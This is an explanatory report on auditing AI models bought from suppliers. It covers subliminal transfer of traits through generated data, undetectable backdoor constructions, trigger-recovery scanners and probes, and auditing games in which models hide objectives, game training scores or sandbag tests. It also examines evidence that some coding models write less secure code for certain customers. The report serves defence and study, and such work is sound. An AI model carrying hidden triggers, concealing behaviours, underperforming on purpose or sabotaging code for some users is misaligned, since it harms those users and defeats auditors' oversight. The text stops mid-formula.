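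The theorem covers a single small training step by a student that imitates the teacher's full output, and it doesn't give the size of the effect. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* points out that transfer is expected when a student is trained on all the teacher's probabilities, but is harder to explain when the student is trained only on the text.

The experiments are consistent with the theorem about shared starting weights. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano had no reliable effect on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, or the other way round. The one clear exception was between OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same weights. The lack of a reliable effect between other models is also evidence against hidden references in the data, because any model should be able to learn from those.

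*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a more detailed explanation. Researchers can often produce a trait by adding a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to a model's internal calculations. On this account, the student learns to imitate the teacher's steering vector. Parts of the vector are specific to one model, so transfer to other models is weaker. When the researchers could not make a model prefer a particular animal by steering, students did not pick up a preference for that animal either.

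Later work found the condition to be less strict. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found weak transfer between different base models through numbers alone. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, report that a related attack using ordinary text works regardless of which model writes the data and which model is trained on it, and that it survives 11 defences that filter or rewrite the data.

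Researchers disagree about whether the data in that attack is free of visible signs. According to Feng and colleagues, follow-up studies found subtle traces of the preference that people and language models could often identify by reading the data. These findings may be compatible, since somebody could notice a slant across thousands of answers without knowing which ones to delete. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) looked for the slant in the text alone and found that different teachers seemed to express the same bias through different words. An inspector may therefore need to know which model wrote a dataset before knowing what to look for.

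Even a perfect description of a dataset would not settle whether it is safe, because its effect can depend on the training method. Feng and colleagues trained student models on the same 25,800 number sequences, generated by a teacher model with a preference for cats. When they updated all the weights, the student named cats as its favourite 3% of the time. When they trained only a very small add-on to the weights, a common way to save money, it did so 87% of the time. With 500,000 sequences, updating all the weights also transferred the preference strongly. An auditor who tested a dataset with one training method could therefore clear it, and a developer who used another could still produce a model with the trait.

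It isn't clear how much of this applies to pre-training. The language-model experiments all involved fine-tuning existing models, whereas pre-training starts from random weights that no teacher normally shares. A pre-training corpus also mixes text from many sources, which might weaken any one teacher's influence. The risk looks greatest when a developer uses one version of a model to write training data for another version with the same base, a practice Cloud and colleagues describe as routine.

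### Which models wrote the data

If a model's traits can pass unseen through the text it writes, a provenance record has to name the model that wrote each machine-written part, and that model's base model, as well as the websites and suppliers. It should also include the model's instructions and any fine-tuning. The owl-loving teacher, for example, differed from an ordinary GPT-4.1 nano only in a few sentences of its prompt. Cloud and colleagues likewise argue that safety evaluations may need to examine where models and data come from as well as how models behave.

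Developers may not want to disclose that they trained on another model's outputs. In September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of secretly training on the outputs of American models. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. It also alleges that Moonshot AI used a significant amount of output from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3, and that the companies sent many requests through intermediaries that hid who was asking.

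These are one government's accusations against a rival country's companies, and some details look wrong. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic released those models later in 2025. The agencies are concerned about the loss of American technology, not hidden traits. Subliminal learning between the American and Chinese models would probably be weak, since they presumably have different base models.

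The accusations still matter to a buyer because, if they are even partly true, companies have released widely used models without disclosing that other companies' models wrote some of the training data. The grid operator's one-page data statement would look the same whether or not this had happened. The operator could ask the supplier which models wrote any of the data, but could not easily check the answer, even with the whole corpus. Text has no reliable label identifying the model that wrote it, and a developer who broke another company's terms of use to get it has good reason to remove any sign of its origin.

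The agencies' advice could make such data riskier. The agencies recommend that American companies "subtly alter responses" to anyone they suspect of large-scale copying, so that the copies are worth less. If companies follow this advice, some corpora will contain answers that a developer deliberately made worse, in ways meant to go unnoticed by the people collecting them.

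## Searching the finished model for hidden behaviour

The grid operator has the model's weights and can run as many tests as it can pay for. If it could show that no input makes the model draft a dangerous switching plan, it would need the training corpus much less and could stop worrying about who had planted what in it.

### Why ordinary testing misses a trigger

An ordinary evaluation would give the model a few thousand realistic requests and have engineers check the plans it produces. If 3,000 requests drawn at random from normal work produce no dangerous plan, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 such requests would produce one. But a backdoor's trigger may never appear in normal work until an attacker uses it, so a model with a backdoor can pass this evaluation as easily as a model without one.

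Nor can the operator try every input. One trigger that researchers often use, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, takes up five tokens in a Llama model. With a list of 32,000 tokens, which is small for a current model, the number of five-token strings is

32,000⁵ ≈ 3.4 × 10²²

At a million strings a second, testing them all would take about a billion years, and many triggers are longer than five tokens.

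A good guess about the trigger makes the search much smaller. If the operator has 500 substations and fears that one of their names is the trigger, it can try each name in 100 different requests, which takes 50,000 tests. Trying every pair of names the same way would take about 12.5 million tests, which is expensive but possible. A trigger that combined a name with an odd phrase elsewhere in the request would still go undetected.

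### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A cleverer search might find a trigger without trying every string, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company delivers a model that looks properly trained but keeps a secret key, which lets it change any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it.

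"Undetectable" has an exact meaning here. Let Train be the honest training procedure and Backdoor the dishonest one. A detector D examines a model and outputs 1 if it thinks the model has a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every detector that runs in a reasonable (polynomial) time, the difference

| Pr[D(h) = 1] − Pr[D(h′) = 1] |, for h from Train and h′ from Backdoor

is negligible. The detector then flags honest models about as often as dishonest ones, which makes it useless.

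The strength of the result depends on the detector's access to the model. If the detector has only black-box access, and so can only query the model, the dishonest trainer can take any classifier and add a routine that checks digital signatures. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but that anyone can check. The routine reads one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and overrides the classifier whenever the signature is valid. To find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original, the detector would have to forge a signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. However, the method is not designed to hide the routine from someone who reads the weights.

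For white-box access, which here includes the training data, the proofs cover two simple kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer. One kind computes

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

The trainer is supposed to draw the vectors gᵢ at random and then learn the weights wᵢ from the data. A dishonest trainer instead draws gᵢ that look random but share a hidden pattern. Adding a small secret vector to any input *x* then shifts the angle inside every cosine by about half a turn, which flips the cosine's sign and therefore the model's verdict. Detecting the pattern would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers assume are hard. The proof for the other kind of network assumes that finding a faint pattern in noisy data is hard.

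In these white-box constructions, the trainer tampers only with the random numbers. It can use exactly the data the bank supplied and follow the agreed algorithm, so even a perfect audit of that data would find nothing wrong.

Further training may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to convert any network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same outputs but doesn't change under further gradient steps. They leave open whether their white-box backdoors can be made to survive further training this way, and whether similar backdoors exist for networks trained with many gradient steps from a random start, as is usual. The white-box proof therefore doesn't cover the operator's language model, but that is no reason to think the model is safe.

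### Why poisoned data is a different case

The theorem is about what a malicious trainer can do, so it doesn't show that every poisoned model is undetectable. Someone who posts 250 malicious pages on a forum doesn't control the random numbers or the weights, and has to hope that ordinary training will produce the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues think that data poisoning would "likely fail to be undetectable", because existing statistical tests can often detect its effects.

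*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved a more specific limit. A trigger can be a rule, such as a style of writing, that covers endless different inputs, so blocking one of them achieves little. But an attacker whose only influence is through labelled examples (this input is a trigger, that one isn't) can't install a rule that a defender has no hope of working out. If training on *m* such examples produced a model that applies the rule, a defender with *m* examples of the same kind can run the same training and get another model that applies it. If a rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it that way either.

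Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the proof. The attacker's success and the defender's rose together when the secret rule was easy to learn, but both stayed at chance when the rule was as hard as a standard cryptographic problem.

The result gives the grid operator little practical help, because the operator would need examples labelled as triggers, and if it had those it would already know about the backdoor. The result also doesn't cover attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights or use their secret to craft the poisoned text. In theory, the operator may be able to detect a backdoor planted by strangers on the internet, but its prospects are much worse if the supplier is the attacker.

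### The TrojAI programme

The most systematic evidence on detection comes from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies. It began in 2020 with image classifiers and later added language models. The organisers trained clean and backdoored models, gave some to research teams for developing detectors, and tested the detectors on models the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches to detection.

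Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in the weights, usually by comparing them with those of models known to be clean or poisoned. It is fast and doesn't require running the model, but it worked less well as models got larger. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would set off a backdoor. It takes far more computing power, but was arguably more successful, especially on larger models.

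In a language-model round in 2024, the best detectors from four teams each had a perfect AUC of 1.0. The backdoors in that round worked more than 95% of the time. Evaluators then tried the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. The results varied widely, and in the worst case a detector did no better than guessing. In a round on question answering, though, weaker backdoors typically lowered a detector's AUC by less than 0.05.

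The results on weaker backdoors matter because an attacker who can try a trigger many times might accept an unreliable backdoor. The perfect scores also came from a contest in which teams could study models made in the same way as the test models, and Reese and colleagues report that detectors easily overfitted to one round. An AUC of 1.0 shows only that some threshold separates the two groups, but a buyer with one model has to pick that threshold without knowing which group the model belongs to.

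False alarms were "a persistent challenge" throughout the programme. Some came from what the researchers call natural trojans, shortcuts that a clean model learns by accident, such as relying on grass to recognise cows. An attacker could exploit these too. Not every such alarm is really false, because an input that reliably produces a dangerous switching plan is a serious problem for the operator even if nobody planted it.

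The evaluators also tested linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take as input a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). For 40 language models, they trained probes to distinguish triggered inputs from ordinary ones. The median AUC at the best layer was 0.993. Backdoors were easier to detect when the response came straight after the trigger (average AUC 0.998) than when it could come anywhere later (0.865). But the evaluators used known triggers to train the probes, and a buyer who knew the trigger wouldn't need a probe to find the backdoor.

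### Recovering triggers from open weights

Microsoft researchers have had some success without knowing the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, took advantage of models' tendency to memorise training data. Their scanner needs the weights and works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce the examples that planted the backdoor, including the trigger.
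2. It groups similar outputs and picks out the strings that recur in them.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of a few harmless questions and looks for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the question almost without reference to the string, its next words become unusually predictable, and its answer differs sharply from the usual one.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers enough to count as a backdoor.

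The researchers tried the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights.

| Models tested | Number | Flagged as backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a fixed hostile sentence after the trigger | 41 | 36 |
| Write insecure code after the trigger | 6 | 5 |
| No backdoor | 13 | 0 |

The scanner missed some triggers because the second step failed to isolate them and others because they did not make the top ten. In one of the insecure-code models, it found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Two earlier detection methods did worse on these models than in the papers that introduced them, which is a reason to be careful with hit rates measured only by a method's inventors. The scanner raised no false alarms, which is encouraging, but it was tested on only 13 clean models. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models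 would still have about a one in 18 chance of flagging none of the 13.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. In their smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger worked about half the time. A backdoor like this is easy to find by brute force, because a search over single tokens needs only one test per token in the vocabulary. Other models required a closer match to the full trigger, and an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

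The method's first three steps need no knowledge of the bad behaviour, but the verdict in the fourth requires a way to measure it. The researchers used one measure for fixed replies and another for insecure code, and the operator would have to build its own for dangerous switching plans. All the backdoors in the study came from fine-tuning, and the scanner might do worse on one from pre-training. The model would have seen the malicious pages among billions of others and then gone through post-training, so it might no longer reproduce them.

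According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner works best when the trigger always leads to the same response. It may miss other triggers, including those that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their models. Microsoft recommends using it as one of several defences.

### Looking for triggers in a model's calculations

Some triggers depend on meaning, so there may be no fixed string to recover. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to quote Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. In one of their backdoored models, they found only weak evidence of the memorised examples that Microsoft's scanner relies on.

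Instead, researchers take a second model that they assume is clean and train it to copy the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy should learn the normal behaviour without the hidden one. They then run both models on 518 groups of new prompts and rank the groups by how much the two models' activations differ. An auditor reads the top-ranked groups for clues about the hidden behaviour.

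On a scale where 1 is perfect, the ranking for the Harry Potter model scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. The ranking for a model with a fixed text trigger scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. The method can therefore direct an auditor's attention, but the scores don't measure how often it raises false alarms, because even a clean model has some group at the top of its list. The test was also somewhat easier than a real audit, since the researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers.

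Auditors may even be able to read a trigger directly from the weights if they have a clean reference. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tested this on models with 360 million weights and six different trigger phrases. With two of its references, the method returned part of the right phrase in all six cases. With a third, it did so in only four and returned a word from a decoy phrase in the other two.

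There are fewer results for backdoors from pre-training. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined an 8-billion-weight model whose developers had planted a harmless backdoor. A nine-token Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. Probes that identify languages from a model's activations still classified the triggered text as English throughout the middle and late layers. An auditor who checked those layers for French would have missed the backdoor.

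Detecting a trigger also doesn't necessarily reveal what causes the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied similar language-switching triggers with sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features that people can try to interpret. Some features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language switch. Here too, the researchers knew the triggers in advance.

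Qin, Hua and colleagues studied a situation closer to the operator's, in which an auditor knows what bad behaviour to fear and wants to find what triggers it. Their tools recovered the trigger in models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group of researchers hides a behaviour in a model and others try to find it without being told what it is. Marks and colleagues ran a well-known game in 2025 using a model trained to have a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its training scored it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams detected the objective, and contrasts this with another game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

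People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. They made 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to admit them. The agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right.

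With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which raised this to 58.0%, used another model to write many varied text openings for the suspect model to continue. This tool was black-box, meaning it needed no access to the suspect model's activations. Tools that read or changed the activations helped on some models but did worse overall than the best black-box tools. Success depended heavily on how the researchers trained the suspect model. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

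Access to the weights is therefore of limited use to an auditor who can't interpret them. Sometimes it made audits less successful. One tool altered the activations to make models more honest, but the altered models often produced false confessions of faults, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%.

A stronger agent would probably find more of the hidden behaviours. But all 56 models had one, and the agent's task was to identify it, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a clean model. A buyer would need to know that rate before rejecting a model based on the agent's findings.

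### Whether more training removes a backdoor

If the operator can't find a backdoor, it may also struggle to train it away. In a 2024 study by Anthropic researchers, known as the "sleeper agents" study, planted behaviours survived the standard kinds of safety training, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues. Adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them, made the backdoors harder to detect.

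*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews several later results that are more hopeful. Probes detected when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave, with AUCs above 0.99, and some needed no examples of the trigger. Adversarial training applied to a model's activations made it easier to remove backdoors without knowing their triggers. But according to the review, an attacker could train a backdoor to evade a known probe. This kind of probe also detects a backdoor only when the trigger appears, so it can protect a model in use but can't show a buyer beforehand that the model has no backdoor.

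Reese, who managed TrojAI, told AFCEA, an American association for military communications, that distilling a model into a smaller one was "a pretty reliable mitigation to remove some of the triggers". The operator would need to choose the smaller model carefully, because one that shares the original's base model can pick up its hidden traits, an effect called subliminal learning. TrojAI's final report still lists complete removal as an unsolved problem, because a defender can weaken a backdoor without being able to tell whether any of it remains.

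### Finding a backdoor and certifying that there is none

A single working trigger proves that a model has dangerous hidden behaviour, even if the search that found it was unreliable. The operator can type it in, watch the model open the wrong breaker in a plan, and show the result to anyone who doubts it. To certify that a model has no backdoor, however, the operator would have to rule out a trigger among all possible inputs, including those it never tried.

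A clean scan can still be worth having. If the operator thinks there is a 1% chance of a backdoor, and Microsoft's scanner would catch 36 out of 41 backdoors of the relevant kind, a clean result lowers the chance to

(0.01 × 5/41) / (0.01 × 5/41 + 0.99) ≈ 0.12%

or about one in 800. This assumes that the scanner never flags a clean model and that any backdoor resembles those in the study. If half of the likely backdoors are of kinds that the scanner always misses, the chance falls only to about 0.56%. The operator has no good way to estimate that share, because it depends on what attackers choose to do, and they can read the same papers and choose a backdoor that the scanner misses.

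Running several scanners makes an attacker's job harder. In TrojAI, combinations of detectors from different teams did better than combinations from one team. But a scanner that has caught known backdoors may still miss new ones, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say they gave up formal guarantees to get a method that works on large models.

Better scanners could eventually make it very hard for an outsider to poison a model unnoticed. But Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a dishonest supplier can plant backdoors in at least some networks that no efficient scanner could detect, even with the weights and the training data. Ruling out these backdoors by inspection would require checking how the supplier trained the network, including where the random numbers came from.

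## Tracing a suspicious behaviour back to its cause

A buyer who catches a model behaving badly still has to work out why. Between November 2025 and October 2026, three companies reported that Chinese models write less secure code when the prompt mentions certain customers. This could be sabotage, a side effect that the developers never noticed, or an accident of how the testers worded their prompts. The grid operator would face the same question if its model made more mistakes in switching plans whenever a request named the operator.

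### The three sets of tests

CrowdStrike, an American security company, tested DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its researchers ran the open weights themselves, so no filter on DeepSeek's servers could affect the results. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), they combined each of 50 coding tasks with 121 versions of a one-line instruction. In the plain version, they told the model it was a helpful assistant that generates code, and in others they added a phrase such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet". They sent every combination five times, which gave 250 responses per version.

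Another AI model graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person graded 85 of the responses as a check, and the AI judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time with the plain instruction and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned, also made the code significantly less secure.

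In May 2026 Booz Allen, a large US government contractor, tested four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in more than 2,800 trials. According to its *What's in America's Code?* (2026), the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130% when the prompt described the customer as part of the US government. The scores of MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro also rose, one by 20% and the other by 5%. Kimi K2.5's score did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%.

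Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It*, describes a test by Hirundo, a company that sells modifications to open-weight models. Hirundo had Qwen3-Coder build the same web service repeatedly, changing only the customer. Users of the service sign up, log in and store a secret. The task is one of 392 in *BAXBENCH* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests whether models can write secure server software by running each finished app and attacking it with ready-made exploits. Hirundo collected 190 apps per customer, and at least one attack succeeded against 70% of those for a US defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one.

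Hirundo also found that nearly 47% of the apps for a Hong Kong democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone's secrets, compared with about 37% of those for neutral customers. Antipov (2026) explains in *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?* that these apps checked whether a user had logged in but not whether the secret belonged to that user.

| | CrowdStrike | Booz Allen | Luria (Hirundo) |
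|---|---|---|---|
| Model | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-Coder | Qwen3-Coder, 30-billion-weight version |
| Customers compared | Tibetan industrial control system and none | US federal agency and none | US and Chinese defence contractors |
| Measure | Share of responses that an AI judge graded as vulnerable | Aggregate vulnerability score | Share of running apps that an attack broke into |
| Result | 27.2% and 19% | Not given as shares | 70% and 59% |
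| Relative rise | 43% | 130% | 19% |

### Why the figures differ

The 130% and 19% figures for Qwen3-Coder measure different things. Suppose a model writes ten apps with one flaw each, then ten more with 23 flaws in total and at least one in each app. A score that adds up flaws rises by 130%, while the share of apps with a flaw stays at 100%. Booz Allen's score may add up flaws in this way, but Booz Allen says little about it except that it used several independent methods. Hirundo's measure is easier to interpret because each attack either succeeds or fails.

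The choice of comparison matters too. Booz Allen's 130% figure comes from comparing prompts for a US federal agency with prompts that named no customer, so it can't separate the effect of "United States" from the effect of "federal agency". Booz Allen also wrote prompts for a Chinese government agency, which would have made a fairer comparison, and for a US power grid operator, but it published no separate vulnerability figures for either. Hirundo's comparison of two defence contractors isolates nationality much better. Its comparison for the Hong Kong group is weaker, because the neutral prompts named either a football fan club or no particular customer. A democracy group in another country would have been a better control.

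Booz Allen counts 3,389 runs in its technical appendix but scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities, because models often refused to write any code. The code they did write may not be typical. An even spread of the 1,016 runs over five models and 27 customer descriptions would give seven or eight per combination, although the testers repeated some tests up to 15 times. The company reports no significance tests. It also says that the Chinese models refused the China-related versions of a set of requests "in all cases", which seems inconsistent with the average refusal rates it gives, from 8% for DeepSeek V4-Pro to 80% for MiniMax M2.5.

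### Interests, criticism and a failed replication

All three companies could profit from these findings. CrowdStrike sells security products. Booz Allen sells AI evaluation and government technology services, as Help Net Security notes in *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*, and Booz Allen's report recommends banning Chinese models from government and critical infrastructure. Hirundo sells the kind of repair its study recommends. These interests are a reason for someone else to repeat the measurements, though they don't make the measurements wrong.

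Uren (2026), in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, also points out how insecure the code was for everybody. A developer whose apps fail 59% of the time even in the better case needs other safeguards, whoever the customer is. Uren objects to Hirundo describing the earlier reports as early evidence of "backdoors", since CrowdStrike had suggested an accidental cause.

One attempt to repeat CrowdStrike's result failed. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by a researcher who posts as gersonkroiz, describes testing two of the sensitive phrases and a control on 20 tasks, five times each. An AI judge found no noticeable difference. Yes-or-no questions about particular flaws, tests of general coding ability, and an automatic code scanner applied to 282 samples from another benchmark showed none either.

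The failed replication is weaker evidence than it seems. With 100 responses per phrase, a test would detect a gap as large as CrowdStrike's only about 28% of the time. The judge in the replication also rated about 85% of the code as vulnerable even without a sensitive phrase, which left little room for an increase. Scanners can miss almost all flaws of this kind. Antipov reports that the scanner Hirundo tried flagged two of 1,840 apps, while real attacks broke into 1,144. gersonkroiz also mentions having no security background and working without some details that CrowdStrike had not published.

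*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), from the news site anoni.net, reported that its writers had found no independent replication of Hirundo's results by 1 November, and no response from the Qwen team.

### Chance and wording

A buyer should rule out chance before looking for a deeper cause. CrowdStrike compared about 120 phrases with the plain instruction. Even if none of them had an effect, about six would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. The Tibet result on its own has a *p*-value of roughly 0.03, which is unremarkable among so many comparisons. CrowdStrike does not mention correcting for the number of comparisons. However, false positives should be spread randomly across the phrases, and the ones CrowdStrike highlights are all politically sensitive in China.

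*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* points out that Hirundo tested fewer comparisons but chose its task because it had shown the clearest gap in a small sample of 11. If the 190 apps per customer were all new, they show that the gap on this task was not just chance in the first sample, but not that a similar gap exists on other tasks.

Testing more apps also wouldn't correct for quirks of wording. Hirundo used one phrase for each contractor, so its figures measure the effect of those two phrases. Using ten descriptions of American firms and ten of Chinese ones would come closer to measuring the effect of nationality.

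A buyer can do this without the corpus or even the weights. The grid operator could choose its tasks in advance, write several descriptions of itself, and compare the model's results under those descriptions with its results under descriptions of grid operators in other countries. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 70% and 59%, it would need about 290 results for each group. If the gap remained, the operator would know that something in training had caused it.

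### A side effect of political training

Chinese law requires public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese developers train their models accordingly. *The CCP accidentally made great model organisms*, by researchers in the MATS training programme, describes Chinese models that refuse to discuss sensitive issues, play them down or lie about them.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model specifically to write insecure code. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which narrow training has much broader effects. A model that learns to respond negatively to "Falun Gong" in political conversations might also do worse work for a customer with that name. The GPT-4.1 model that became malicious after training on insecure code is an example of emergent misalignment, but in that case the insecure code was the cause, whereas CrowdStrike suggests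 that in DeepSeek's model it may be a side effect of other training.

Some evidence fits this account. Booz Allen could read the private reasoning that some of the models write before answering, and it describes a case in which MiniMax M2.5 quoted a rule against military assistance, went ahead anyway, and wrote buggier code than usual. But the models that refuse most don't show the largest gaps, as we would expect if political training were the whole explanation. MiniMax refused 80% of the sensitive requests and its vulnerability score rose by at most 20%, while Qwen3-Coder refused 54% and its score rose by 130%. Four models are too few to settle the matter, and refusals are only a rough measure of political training.

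The best test would be to repeat post-training without the political examples and see whether the gap disappears. Only the supplier can do this, because only it has the examples. An outsider with open weights could take a model that has no gap, train it to give censored answers, and check whether its code gets worse for certain customers. This test is weaker because a positive result would show that political training can cause the effect, but not that it did so in Qwen3-Coder.

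### Associations from pre-training

The gap might instead come from ordinary text in the corpus. News stories and security reports often mention defence contractors because somebody has hacked them, so a model might learn to associate contractors with vulnerable code without any developer intending it.

If a supplier also publishes the model from before post-training, the buyer can check whether that version shows the gap. A pre-trained model doesn't follow instructions reliably, so the tester would give it the start of a program with the customer's name in a comment and let it continue. A gap at this stage would mean that post-training wasn't needed to produce it. No gap would be less informative, because post-training might have brought out an association that was already in the pre-trained model.

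DeepSeek's smaller models offer another way to separate the stages. DeepSeek trained a Llama model with 70 billion weights on answers written by R1, and CrowdStrike found that the resulting model had much the same biases as R1, often in a more extreme form. Meta pre-trained the original Llama model on its own corpus, and anyone can download it and check it for the gap. If the original doesn't have the gap, training on R1's answers must have introduced it, so a model can acquire the gap without DeepSeek's pre-training corpus. R1 itself could still have got it from pre-training.

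Even a gap that clearly came from pre-training could be deliberate. Somebody could have planted pages that link certain customers with bad code, and the resulting model would behave just as if it had learned the link from the news. To distinguish the two cases, an auditor would need the pages and information about where they came from.

### Deliberate insertion

A developer who wanted to sabotage American customers could train a model on examples that pair them with flawed code and everyone else with good code. The reported gaps don't look much like an efficient way to do this, because Hirundo's attacks also broke into most of the Chinese contractor's apps, and any outsider could exploit the same flaws. But a saboteur might prefer a small difference because it is easy to deny.

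The model's behaviour can't show whether the gap is deliberate, since an accidental gap may produce the same behaviour. Booz Allen says it has no proof of intent. According to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*, Hirundo also acknowledges, in an appendix, that its study can't show whether anyone created the gap on purpose. Good evidence of intent would be training examples that pair particular customers with flawed code, together with records of who made them and why. A buyer could get this evidence only from the supplier, an insider or an investigation with legal powers.

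### What editing the weights showed

Hirundo tried to remove the gap with what it calls behavioural unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget a particular behaviour. It targeted Qwen3-Coder's political alignment and, according to Antipov, used no coding tasks or customer descriptions from the experiment. On Hirundo's own benchmark, the share of answers with censorship, propaganda or pro-Chinese bias fell from 46.6% to 4%. The gaps in code security shrank too:

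| | Original model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitable apps, US and Chinese contractors | 70% and 59% | 56% and 55% |
| Leaked secrets, Hong Kong group and neutral customers | 47% and 37% | 26% and 30% |
| Exploitable apps after a security instruction, US contractor and neutral customers | 74% and 59% | 49% and 48% |

Hirundo ran the model itself and sent requests that were identical except for the customer's name, so only the weights and the name could have produced a consistent difference. There was already little doubt, then, that the vulnerability is in the weights, which Luria claims the study proves. The edit doesn't show which part of the weights contains it either.

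The evidence that political alignment causes the gap is suggestive but based on small numbers. The gap between the contractors shrank from 11 points to 1, and the standard error of that change is about seven points. A change at least this large would occur by chance about one time in six. The change for the Hong Kong group is harder to attribute to chance, at about one in 55, and all the gaps shrank together.

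The edit also seems to have done more than remove a political trigger, because the neutral customers' apps became more secure too, with leaks falling from 37% to 30%. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports that the edited model still had one significant gap, between the US contractor and neutral customers. Hirundo interprets this gap as an effect of the type of organisation rather than the country. A useful control would be to use the same amount of training to make the model forget something unrelated to politics. If that also closed the gaps, they would probably be fragile enough for almost any further training to disturb them.

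Even a perfectly clean result would provide little evidence of where an association came from, because unlearning might remove it whether it came from news stories, political post-training or examples that a saboteur wrote. An edit like this could be a reasonable repair for the grid operator, provided it tested the edited model on its own tasks, but the edit would not show whether the supplier could be trusted with the next version.

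### Data attribution

Data attribution means estimating which training items caused a behaviour. The most direct method is to take out the suspected items and train again. If *m*(D) is the size of the gap in a model trained on data D, the effect of a subset S is

m(D) − m(D without S)

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so the operator's model, with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, took about 7 × 10²³ operations. Repeating that training would take three weeks on a thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Results also vary between runs, so a developer would want several runs with the suspected data and several without. Repeating only post-training would take far less computation, so a supplier could test the political explanation relatively easily.

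Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. Let *m*(θ) now measure the gap directly from the weights θ. For example, it could be how much less likely the model is to write the line that checks who owns a secret when the customer is American. If the developer removed one document *z* from a corpus of *n* documents, the change in *m* would be approximately

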